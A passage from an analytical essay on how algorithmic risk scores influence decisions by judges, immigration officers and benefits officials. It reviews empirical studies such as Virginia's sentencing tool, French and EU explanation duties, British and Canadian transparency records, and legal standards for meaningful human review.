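The last design uses cut-off scores. Many tools turn points into categories, so two offenders one point apart can receive different recommendations. They are otherwise nearly alike, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cut-off is probably due to the recommendation. The method shows little about people far from the cut-off, whose cases may be too clear for any recommendation to matter.

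### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. From July 2002, courts across the state used a points-based tool to identify them among people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. When an offender scored below the cut-off, the cover sheet sent to the judge had a tick in a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", a recommendation the judge could ignore.

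Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the tool with both the cut-off method and a before-and-after comparison. For the cut-off they estimated

$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta_1 s_i + \beta_2 h_i + \beta_3 s_i h_i + \beta_4 X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $Y_i$ is the outcome for offender $i$, such as incarceration, and $s_i$ is the risk score, measured from the cut-off. The term $h_i$ is 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it, $X_i$ covers other facts such as the offense and the guideline sentence, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything left over. Sentences may rise gradually with the score for reasons unrelated to the tick, and the terms with $s_i$ absorb that. The coefficient of interest is $\beta_2$, the jump at the cut-off itself.

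Offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac found no similar jump at the cut-off in age, race, gender or prior convictions, which makes it unlikely that officials had adjusted scores to put favored offenders below it.

The difference in the raw figures was much larger. Judges diverted 44 percent of offenders recommended for diversion and 16 percent of those without a recommendation, a gap of 28 points. Most of that gap cannot safely be counted as influence, because people with low scores tend to be older and have shorter records, and many would have received a lenient sentence anyway. The two comparisons differ slightly, since diversion can also mean a shorter jail term, but they show how much agreement between judges and recommendations can overstate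 the effect of a recommendation.

For the before-and-after comparison, Stevenson and Doleac looked at fiscal years 2000 to 2004, with offenders not eligible for a score as the comparison group. The tool had no net effect on how many nonviolent offenders were incarcerated or for how long. But sentences rose by about 10 percent for the fifth of offenders with the highest predicted risk and fell by about 7 percent for the fifth with the lowest. The legislature had meant the tool only to reduce punishment, but judges also responded to an unticked box by punishing those offenders more.

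A separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. Offenders just above its first cut-off received sentences about 34 percent longer than those just below, but average sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent after Virginia adopted the tool. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they could cite a low score to defend a lenient sentence if it later drew public anger. If that explanation is right, the score changed decisions by reducing judges' exposure to blame, even if they learned nothing about the offender from it.

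The effect on nonviolent offenders faded. When Stevenson and Doleac repeated the cut-off analysis for successive two-year periods, the jump was largest in the first, fiscal years 2003 and 2004. In most later periods they could not distinguish it from zero. Over the same years, judges diverted 45 to 50 percent of the people the tool recommended at first, and still diverted 35 to 40 percent by the end of the data in 2017. Someone who tracked only how often judges followed the recommendation would have seen a gentle decline and missed that the tool's measured influence had nearly disappeared. Judges may have tried the tool and found it unhelpful, or the effects of training and novelty may have worn off.

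Judges also departed from the tool by being more lenient with young offenders. Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, more than the 9 points for five or more earlier terms of incarceration. But judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert offenders under 23 than older ones with the same score and guideline sentence. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and Stevenson and Doleac think that judges were applying this tradition, not misjudging the risk. Even so, use of the tool raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. If judges had followed the tool in every case, the increase would have been about 15 percentage points.

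The racial differences in how judges departed from the tool are harder to defend. Among offenders with high scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black offenders than white offenders with similar scores and guideline sentences. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparities statewide, though their estimates don't rule out a moderate one. In the courts that responded most to the tool, sentences for Black offenders rose by about 17 percent relative to those for white offenders, partly because Black offenders had higher scores and partly because judges treated similar scores differently by race.

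These results are all presented as judges' decisions, but about nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the score while they negotiated. Some of the score's influence probably occurred before the judge saw the file. In the 2024 journal version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac again report no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

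### Laboratory studies

An experimenter, unlike a court, can ask the same person for a judgment before and after showing them the output. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants in an experiment on bail decisions by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, 2019) changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after they saw the machine's advice. This measures influence directly, but a low figure does not show that people resist advice, because anyone whose first prediction already matched the machine's had no reason to change it.

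Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked whether people rely on a tool when they should. They built a risk tool from the records of 47,141 released felony defendants and a second one for loans, and recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Almost every way of presenting the tool made participants' predictions more accurate, but participants could not tell how accurate the tool or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the tool more when it performed better. They also responded to it in racially biased ways. An average gain in accuracy therefore does not show that people know when to trust a tool.

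*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* tested the warnings that the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires with COMPAS scores, in an experiment with 878 Americans who had jury experience. They judged fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence in those estimates, but did not change their decisions to grant bail or make them better at identifying who would reoffend.

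None of these participants were judges, and their answers did not decide whether anyone went to jail. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people handle advice in general than of how often a trained judge will follow it.

### What judges say and what they do

Surveying judges is easier than using any of these designs, but judges can consider a score without changing their decisions because of it. In a statewide survey of Virginia judges, which Stevenson and Doleac cite, half said that they always or almost always considered the results of the nonviolent tool, and 38 percent said that they relied mainly on judicial experience. Yet outside the tool's first years, its effect at the cut-off was mostly too small to detect.

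People may also understate how much an output influences their decisions. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, had eight sitting judges in two states think aloud while deciding invented cases modeled on real ones. All the judges came from districts that use the Public Safety Assessment. Most said that they cared about the charge and the defendant's history and paid little attention to the scores. One reported never looking at the recommendations in court. Yet a judge who claimed to rely mostly on the case details also described accepting the recommendation when it was at either end of the scale. Another called the risk factors the most important part of the report, but would default to the recommendation for consistency unless it differed greatly from the judge's own view.

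A third judge believed that the court had been "asked to defer to the PSA" so that researchers could assess the tool. One of Yacoby's co-authors, who had attended the training, remembered a weaker message, that judges kept the final say but nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed its recommendations. An agency that checks only its written policy would not find out that a judge had taken a remark about research as something close to an instruction.

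Yacoby and colleagues give two reasons to suspect that judges understate a tool's influence. People are poor at describing their own reasoning, and in earlier experiments they underestimated how much algorithmic advice influenced them. Judges may also have a motive to play down the tool's influence, since admitting dependence on a score could threaten their independence and professional standing. The study had only eight judges and no real defendants, so it cannot establish how much judges understate the influence.

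Sometimes the judges' accounts are right. In 2020, after years of public criticism, Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool that no longer showed judges a score. For offenders at low or high risk, it printed the words "Additional Information" on a form to suggest ordering a background report. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 of the state's judges, along with probation officers and sentencing commission staff, and found that nearly all the judges ignored the tool. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could recall it affecting a decision to order a report. One judge, unable to believe that the county had such a tool, phoned a supervisor during the interview. Most of the judges who did know about it found it useless.

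Fifteen interviews would not prove much alone, especially as only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached took part. But the commission's own figures showed no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool was introduced. Because what the judges said matches what they did, this is one of the clearest recorded cases of decision-makers disregarding a tool. The agreement rate would again have been misleading, because some judges order a report in every case that goes to trial, so their decisions match every "Additional Information" notice even if they never read one.

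Records of how often judges follow a tool can mislead if officers have influenced its output before the judge sees it. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work with pretrial tools, most of them in Virginia, where the officers who prepare the reports may override a recommendation if they justify it in writing. Many also described informal ways of changing the inputs or the result, some of which left no digital trace. For example, one item on the form asks whether the defendant is employed, and an officer said he counted 20 hours of work a week as employment, whether or not the person paid tax on it. If an officer answers such questions to get the result he wants, the file will show a judge agreeing with the tool even though the officer steered the recommendation.

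A statement such as "I considered the score but gave it little weight" is evidence of what the judge believes, or is willing to say. It can be sincere but wrong, so it does not measure the score's influence. It is still useful because it commits the judge to reasons that a higher court can test. A tentative decision written down before the judge sees the output provides a better measure, though an imperfect one, because a person who has just committed to a view on paper may be more reluctant to change it.

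### The dispute over automation bias

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think many lawyers' worry about automation bias is overdone for American courts. They conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite frequent overrides, the fading effect in Virginia, and a randomized trial in Wisconsin in which access to the PSA made no significant difference to judges' error rates.

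This is good evidence that judges do not simply rubber-stamp recommendations. It is weaker evidence against automation bias, which means following the tool when one should not. A judge who overrides half of all recommendations may still accept the other half without thought. To detect that, researchers would need to find cases in which the output was demonstrably wrong, such as the miscounted pending charge in Jonathan Mercedes's report, and count how often judges noticed the error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also acknowledge that the best studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

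Officials in an administrative agency may behave differently from judges, because they answer to superiors in a way that judges do not. On June 5, 2017, ICE changed its detention software so that it could no longer recommend release, only detention or referral to a supervisor. It also made fewer referrals than before. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions before and after that date. Releases fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. The people under arrest had not suddenly become more dangerous, and a gradual shift in enforcement is unlikely to explain such an abrupt drop. Albright also found that changed recommendations led to changed bail decisions in Kentucky.

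Hausman found that officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often after the change, even though the software now recommended detention in more than 90 percent of cases. The Intercept (2020) reported that officers at the New York office had departed from the software's recommendations less than 1 percent of the time since 2017. According to a lawsuit against the agency, immigration judges later released about 40 percent of ICE detainees on bond. The judges decided later, and perhaps with more information, so the gap does not measure the officers' errors. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that officers were weighing each case individually.

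This may not be automation bias. Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of the recommendations to detain. If they had simply trusted the software, they would have followed both kinds of recommendation. Instead, they followed it when it recommended what the agency seemed to want, and Hausman suggests that their lack of independence may explain the pattern. After the change, supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. An officer in that position may know that the software is wrong and follow it anyway. Training in how to resist automation bias would not help much, because the pressure comes from the supervisor.

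Grimon and Mills's social workers were also agency employees with minutes to decide on each family, but they did not defer in this way. Among the children the tool scored as high risk, workers with access to it were able to identify some who later came to little harm. They knew which facts the tool left out, and some had helped design it. The county supervisor sat in on the team's discussion of a case, whereas the ICE supervisor could reverse the officer's decision afterward, but the two agencies differ in too many other ways to tell whether this explains the result.

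## Documenting the role of the output

Studies of how AI outputs influence decisions have used data that most people never see. Someone who has lost a benefit or a visa can't run an experiment to measure that influence. That person and any court that later reviews the decision depend on what the agency recorded about the output.

### Three kinds of record

An agency's public description sets out how a tool fits into a process. An explanation is written for one person and describes how the tool figured in the decision about them. A log lists the events of each case, such as the output, the time an official opened it and the decision that followed. These records provide different information, though officials tend to call all of this "transparency".

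| Record | What a reader can learn | What a reader cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public description | That the tool exists, what it is for, what data it uses and who is supposed to decide | Whether staff use it as described, or what happened in any one case |
| Explanation to the person affected | Which facts and which output counted in that case, and so what to contest | Whether the agency's account is accurate, or how the agency treats other people |
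| Case log | What the output was, when the official opened it, what the official did next, and how often each pattern recurs | What the official was thinking, or would have decided without the output |

Jonathan Mercedes's drug case shows why one record is rarely enough. The judge's reasons revealed that a pending charge had been miscounted. No one could have found this error from New Jersey's published decision framework or from a log with only the recommendation and the order.

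Most legal duties concern public descriptions and explanations. The EU's AI Act will also require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers to keep those logs for at least six months. But except for remote biometric identification, the Act sets only general aims for what the logs must contain. A system could comply if it recorded every output but not what the official did with it.

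### The French duty, item by item

France has one of the most detailed duties to explain. Article L.311-3-1 of its Code of Relations between the Public and the Administration (CRPA), which dates from 2016, covers individual decisions that an agency bases on "algorithmic processing". The government's guidance, data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'inventaire des principaux traitements algorithmiques*, applies that term even to an Excel workbook or a paper scoring grid, so a points table like New Jersey's would qualify.

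According to Etalab (2020), the French government's open-data team, agencies must publish the rules of the main algorithms they use in individual decisions, put a notice on each such decision, and give individual information to anyone affected who asks for it.

The prime minister's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* specifies what the notice and the individual information must contain. The notice must state the purpose of the processing, the right to ask for more information, and how to use that right. The template in data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite* does this in a few lines, using the calculation of a tax bill as its example of a purpose. People who read such a notice learn that software played a part in the decision, but not how large a part.

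They have to ask for that, and the agency must then give them four items in intelligible form. This duty doesn't apply to American criminal courts, but Mercedes's drug case is documented well enough to show what a full answer would contain.

| Item owed on request | What the answer would be for Mercedes |
|---|---|
| The degree and mode of the processing's contribution to the decision | The framework recommended against release. The judge considered this, found an error in the report and ordered release |
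| The data and their sources | Age, charges, convictions, missed court dates and past incarceration, from criminal and court records |
| The parameters and any weights, as applied to the person | For the pending charge, one point toward the missed-hearing score and three toward the new-arrest score, and so on for each entry |
| The operations carried out | Add up the points, convert them to scores, and apply the framework's rules on scores and charges |

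The item on degree and mode is the unusual one because it requires an agency to state how much the output counted, which the phrase "a human decides" does not specify. But the decree provides no scale for "degree", so an agency could reply that it used the score "as support" and treat that as a full answer. The agency may also withhold anything that would reveal a legally protected secret. If it does not reply within a month, the law treats the silence as a refusal.

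### What happened in 163 French judgments

The duty has had little effect in court. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) reports 163 rulings that dealt with Article L.311-3-1 in the open database of France's administrative courts from June 2022 to August 2024. Only one, issued by the administrative court of Cergy-Pontoise in December 2022, annulled a decision because the notice was missing. The annulled decision was a demand that someone repay housing benefit.

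All but two of the rulings concerned welfare payments. France's family benefits offices use software to score recipients for risk and decide whose files to check. An inspector examines the file, and the office then demands back whatever it thinks it overpaid. Claimants argued that the demand should have carried a notice. The courts nearly always held that the software had only selected the file, and that a person had decided to demand repayment after an inspection.

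The courts have a point about the debt. If an inspector correctly finds that someone received 1,000 euros too much, the sum is the same whether software picked the file or it was drawn at random. But without the score there might have been no inspection, and so no demand for repayment. The output influenced who had to repay, even if it didn't affect the amount. Recipients can't argue that the scoring discriminates unless they know it exists. The French Senate added the notice, over the government's objections, to give them that knowledge.

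The judges disagreed about what the article covers. Eight rulings dismissed the argument because the decision did not rest *solely* on an algorithm, a condition the article doesn't contain. Five others, including one from France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, applied the article to decisions that rest on an algorithm "in whole or in part". The confusion probably comes from the data protection act. In 2018 the Senate wanted to make clear that a missing notice voids a decision, but the government put this penalty in that act, where it covers only fully automated decisions. The penalty took effect in July 2020, but the family benefits offices still seemed to display no notices, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale.

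In 37 rulings, judges reasoned that the notice only helps people request documents, so leaving it out could not make a decision unlawful. In five rulings, judges faulted claimants for failing to prove that an algorithm was involved. That is a harsh demand, since the agency held the proof and had left out the notice that should have alerted them.

The Défenseur des droits (2025), France's rights ombudsman, has tried to close the gap by applying the SCHUFA judgment to this kind of scoring. Ducros and colleagues doubt that the judgment applies. The EU Court treated SCHUFA's score as a decision separate from the bank's refusal. On that logic, recipients might do better to challenge both their selection for inspection and the demand for money. No French court had ruled on this when Ducros and colleagues wrote.

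The 163 rulings are a narrow sample. One lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimants in 90 percent of the cases, and he raised the missing notice as one argument among several. Claimants won about two-fifths of the cases on other grounds, so losing this argument often made no difference to the result. Some rejections of the argument were plainly right on the facts. In Bordeaux, for example, parents blamed a school-placement program that the authorities did not use for the year group in question.

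The rulings are also little evidence of what agencies hand over when people ask, because only one concerned a refused request for documents. The same research group had tested this in 2023 with requests about fourteen algorithms in the public and private sectors, from metro turnstiles to the detection of tax fraud. Six requests received a substantive reply, and five of those replies were refusals. The other came from the public employment agency, Pôle emploi, which sent the source code of a program that sorts job seekers' emails by priority.

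### What an explanation must contain

The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22) implies that source code alone would not count as an explanation under the GDPR. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had reached its score, it told her that it had given certain sociodemographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

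An Austrian court held that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied, so CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's answer.

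The EU Court defined the duty differently. The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can tell which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must give this explanation even when the system is complex. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

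Mercedes would have learned from an explanation of this kind that his scores would have been 4 and 4 instead of 5 and 6 without the pending charge. Anyone who knew the dates of his arrests could then have spotted the mistake. But the explanation covers only the output, so he would not have learned whether the judge would have decided differently. Applicants usually want to know this most when a person makes the final decision.

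CK's case also exposes a weakness of short explanations, since the one the agency gave her was easy to understand but apparently untrue. The Vienna court worried that the right to an explanation would be worthless if companies could satisfy it with wrong information. The EU Court replied that CK could use her general right of access to obtain the profile the phone company had relied on, and that the agency had to explain why the two results differed. This helps people who have already found a contradiction, but those who receive a consistent false explanation have much less evidence to challenge it. That is a reason to let a regulator or court see the log.

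The ruling applies to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. After SCHUFA, these include scores that a decision-maker draws on strongly, but probably not scores that an official weighs lightly among other evidence.

### Article 86, and whether it applies yet

Article 86 of the AI Act should fill much of that gap, because it has no requirement that the decision be fully automated. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer if several conditions are met:

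- The deployer took the decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already provides the same right, and no lawful exception applies.

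Under Article 86, the deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The French list is more precise about the processing, since it includes the weights. Article 86 covers more of the decision, because the "main elements" include the official's other grounds, while all four French items concern the algorithm. An agency that fully met both duties would give a good account of a case.

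The words "on the basis of" could cause the same problem as their counterpart in France. If courts read them as the French judges did, an agency that uses software to select files for inspection would not have to explain the software when it later demands money back.

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, because the 2026 postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed part includes Article 6, which determines what counts as a high-risk system. In *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, the European Commission explained that under its proposed delay, no system would be high-risk until Article 6 applied, so nobody would be subject to Article 86 and it would have no practical effect. The final law postponed the same sections, so the reasoning still holds. A claimant could reply that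 Annex III itself lists the systems, but the slides give a good idea of how regulators will treat such a claim.

The right should therefore become usable on December 2, 2027. But under amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use on December 2, 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, so a benefits office that installs a scoring tool in 2027 and does not significantly change its design may have no duty under Article 86 until that deadline.

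### Describing a tool in advance: Britain and Canada

The British and Canadian governments rely more on documents that an agency completes once for each tool. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing these tools publicly, and the government announced in 2024 that central departments would have to use it. Departments describe how the tool fits into and influences the decision process, what information it gives the decision-maker, which decisions people make, and how they can review the result. The template also has fields for staff training and appeals.

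These are the right topics, but the answers describe only how a department plans to use the output. A department can truthfully write that a caseworker reviews every recommendation, even if the review takes ten seconds. In June 2017, ICE's software lost the ability to recommend release, but ICE could have described the output as a recommendation to officers both before and after that change.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores the system's likely impact. Higher scores bring stricter requirements. Departments describe the system's role in the decision and how to interpret its output. The questionnaire covers whether a human can override the system's decisions and whether the department has a process for logging overrides.

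Both are yes-or-no questions, and a yes counts as a safeguard that can help lower the impact score, even if no official has yet overridden a recommendation. Readers of the published answers can learn that a log should exist, but not how many overrides it contains, what reasons officials gave, or whether anyone reads it. The log also would not show how often officials followed a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected, because those cases involve no override.

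Many assessments never reach the public. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by researchers at Western University in which only 4 percent of 303 automated government tools had a publicly available assessment. The directive may not cover all 303 tools, but exemptions alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

*Bureaucratic Silences* is mainly about a newer record, the public register of AI systems that the Canadian government released in November 2025. Das and colleagues read all 409 entries, from 42 federal bodies, and coded what each contained about data, procedures and human judgment. About 86 percent of the systems are for use by government employees, so it matters what those employees do with the output. The register has fields for a system's purpose, capabilities, data sources, developer and results, but the entries rarely cover how staff learn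 to interpret an output, recognize a failure or combine the output with their own judgment. Many also contain nothing about error.

Canada's border agency, for example, uses a search tool called SSAName3 to flag travelers and goods as high-risk. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Yet a reader can't tell from its entry whether a flag is advice, automatically triggers a search, or is something officers glance at and mostly ignore, so the flag's role could be almost anything from background information to the sole basis for a decision.

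The register also has gaps. Chinook, software that immigration officers use to process visa, study permit and work permit applications, does not appear under that name, despite years of public controversy. An applicant who searches for it will find nothing, whether the department left it out or listed it under another name.

Das and colleagues studied only the register, and their coding of its entries involved interpretation. An agency with a poor entry may still train its staff well and keep excellent logs. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that an outsider cannot use the register to find out how much most of these outputs influence decisions. More fields would help only if departments filled them with specific information.

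### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Agencies have three main objections to fuller records. The most practical is that they take longer to complete. If Canadian visa officers really spend under two minutes on an application, a form that takes another two would more than double the time spent on each one. In a benefits office with 50,000 decisions a year, two extra minutes per case would add about 1,670 hours, roughly one full-time job.

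The office can save much of that time because software can automatically record the output, the version of the tool, the inputs and the times. Officials need to type only their own view and reasons, and the office could ask for those in every case that goes against the claimant and in a random 5 percent of the rest. In this example, the random sample adds at most 83 hours of work a year. Sampling would not meet a duty to explain each decision on request, but it would let the office estimate how often the output changes decisions. Officials may take more care when they know a case is in the sample, so the estimate may make them look somewhat more careful than they usually are.

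Trade secrecy is a better reason for withholding a formula than for withholding the role of the output. Northpointe could keep the weights in COMPAS secret, but that secrecy does not cover how much a Wisconsin judge relied on the score. An agency can always describe what its own staff did. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that claims its formula is a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access wherever a trade secret was at stake. Review by a regulator or court is slow and costly for someone with a 10-euro phone contract, and it works only if the regulator has staff who can understand the material.

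People who know how a score is calculated may game it by changing their behavior. How serious this is depends on the factor. The PSA's weights are public, but nobody can change an old conviction, and if people attend their hearings to avoid points for missed court dates, the court gets what it wanted. The danger is greater when a factor is easy to change and only loosely related to what the agency cares about, such as the time of day someone files a claim. The agency then has good reason to keep the exact weight from the public, and Das and colleagues accept that some vagueness about security tools may be deliberate. The agency could still tell a claimant afterward which facts mattered, and give an auditor the rest.

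Secrecy does not prevent gaming either. Some of the visa applicants who guess at bank balance thresholds will presumably move money around based on a wrong guess. When officers adjust the inputs themselves, as some did in Virginia, a detailed log makes the changes easier to detect.

### A specimen record

In an invented example, a claimant asks a benefits office to renew a housing benefit of 310 euros a month. The office's software estimates the chance that a claim contains an error, as a score from 0 to 100. Under the decision framework, a score below 40 leads to a recommendation to renew, a score from 40 to 69 to a recommendation to renew but ask for documents, and a score of 70 or above to a recommendation to suspend payment until someone has checked the claim. The table shows two ways of recording the same decision.

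| Field | Uninformative entry | Informative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Official's view before opening the output | (blank) | Renew at 310 euros. Entered at 10:04; output opened at 10:11 |
| Output | Risk score consulted | Score 75; recommendation to suspend payment. Tool version 3.2, framework of January 2026 |
| Data and weights | Administrative data | Employers' wage reports more than 20 percent above declared wages, 35 points; move in the past year, 20; two employers, 10; late declaration, 10 |
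| Check of the inputs | Data verified | One employer reported March wages twice. The true difference is 2 percent, so the score falls to 40 and the recommendation becomes to renew and ask for documents |
| Other evidence | Full file reviewed | Payslips for January to May; rent receipts; lease for the previous address |
| Decision | Approved | Renew at 310 euros without interruption; claimant to send the new lease within 30 days |
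| Role of the output | Used as support | It changed the decision in one respect. The points for the move led me to notice that the lease was out of date. I gave no weight to the recommendation to suspend, because it resulted from the duplicate wage entry |
| What would have changed the output | (blank) | Without the move, the corrected score would have been 20, and the recommendation would have been to renew without asking for documents |

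Every entry in the middle column could be true. But "Used as support" would also be true if the official had suspended payment because of the score alone, or had ticked the box out of habit without looking at the score. Because the entry doesn't distinguish between these cases, a claimant couldn't contest it or an auditor learn from it.

The entries on the right cover everything on the French list and the main elements of the decision, which Article 86 will require. The last row is the kind of comparison the EU Court suggested in CK's case. The claimant doesn't need the whole table. A letter could explain in four sentences that the software flagged the claim because of a wage difference and a recent move, that the wage figure was wrong and the office has corrected it, that an official has renewed the benefit, and that the office needs the new lease.

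Even this record can't prove that the software changed the outcome, since the official might have spotted the old lease anyway. With 1,000 such records, an auditor could count how often officials changed their view after opening the output, in which direction, and how often they caught a wrong input. If officials changed their view in only three cases, the office would have to justify the tool on the basis of time saved.

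## The power and the grounds to disregard an output

In the invented record, the benefits official set aside a recommendation to suspend payment. The official needed the power to do this, so the software and the office's rules had to allow a different result. The official also needed a ground, or good reason, which the duplicate wage entry provided. A person can have either without the other. An official who may override any output but does so on a hunch has no ground. An ICE officer with strong evidence that a detainee will turn up for court has a ground, but little power to act on it if a supervisor reverses every release.

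Lawmakers have dealt mostly with the power to disregard an output, and less with the grounds for doing so. Requiring a way to reject outputs is easier than listing the cases in which a decision-maker should reject them.

### What makes the power real

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly a rule about product design. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

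- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The list sets no conditions for disregarding or overriding an output, but it doesn't oblige anyone to do either. A provider that supplies a clear manual and a working reject button has probably met most of the duty, even if no official ever presses the button. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires an actual check only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed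 it. This rule doesn't apply in policing, migration and border control where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Providers also lack an agreed way to show that oversight works. If they followed an official EU standard, regulators would presume that they comply. But only a standard on quality management had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month.

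Under section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since February 5, 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. A solely automated decision is usually lawful, but if it significantly affects someone, the organization responsible must tell them about it and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

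The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can, with Parliament's approval, declare that a particular practice does or does not qualify. In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, gave a fuller account in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*. The ICO says a reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should take the relevant data into account. The reviewer should also have the authority to change the decision and the training to understand the system. This applies to every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough, and neither is human involvement in designing the system.

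The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code. The new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on September 30, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), so the Commission will now decide the final wording.

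California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. They cover businesses, not courts or public agencies. For human involvement to count under the rules, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyze it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. A business that uses the technology to decide about someone's loan, home or job without such a reviewer must give that person advance notice and, with exceptions, a chance to opt out. As adopted, these duties apply from January 2027.

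| Condition | EU AI Act | UK, ICO draft | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Overseers can learn the system's limits and interpret its output | Reviewers have the training to understand its logic, limits and risks | Reviewers know how to interpret and use the output |
| Other information | No express requirement | Reviewers take into account the data and factors behind the decision | Reviewers analyze any other relevant information |
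| Time | No minimum, but deployers must provide "support" | No minimum, but the review must precede the decision's effect | No minimum |
| Authority | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output | Reviewers have discretion to alter the decision | Reviewers can make or change the decision |

Only California clearly requires information from outside the tool. This may be the most important condition, because a person who sees only a score has little chance of noticing that it is wrong.

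Under another part of the British Act, which covers the intelligence services, a decision counts as automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer's power to reject the decision is therefore enough to prevent it from counting as automated, even if the officer never uses that power.

### An approval in eight seconds

Suppose another official in the benefits office opens a recommendation to suspend a claimant's payments and confirms it eight seconds later. At a reading speed of 240 words a minute, the official could read 32 words in that time.

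Under Article 14, the provider may have met all its obligations, and the dispute would be over whether the office gave its staff enough support. The decision would almost certainly count as solely automated under the ICO's draft, and it would count as having no human involvement under California's definition, if that definition covered a benefits office.

A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* closely resembles this one. An employer's software rates job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but studies the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although the manager issues them. A manager can therefore make both human and automated decisions with the same software. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to had believed that their tools only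 supported decisions.

The time a file stays open doesn't prove whether an official reviewed it properly. An official who opens it for eight seconds may have read it the day before, or may need only one verified fact to settle the claim, while a file left open for ten minutes may not have been read at all. A pattern over many cases is better evidence. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarized the regulator's earlier view that decisions may count as solely automated when reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The regulator also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalize them for overriding the system.

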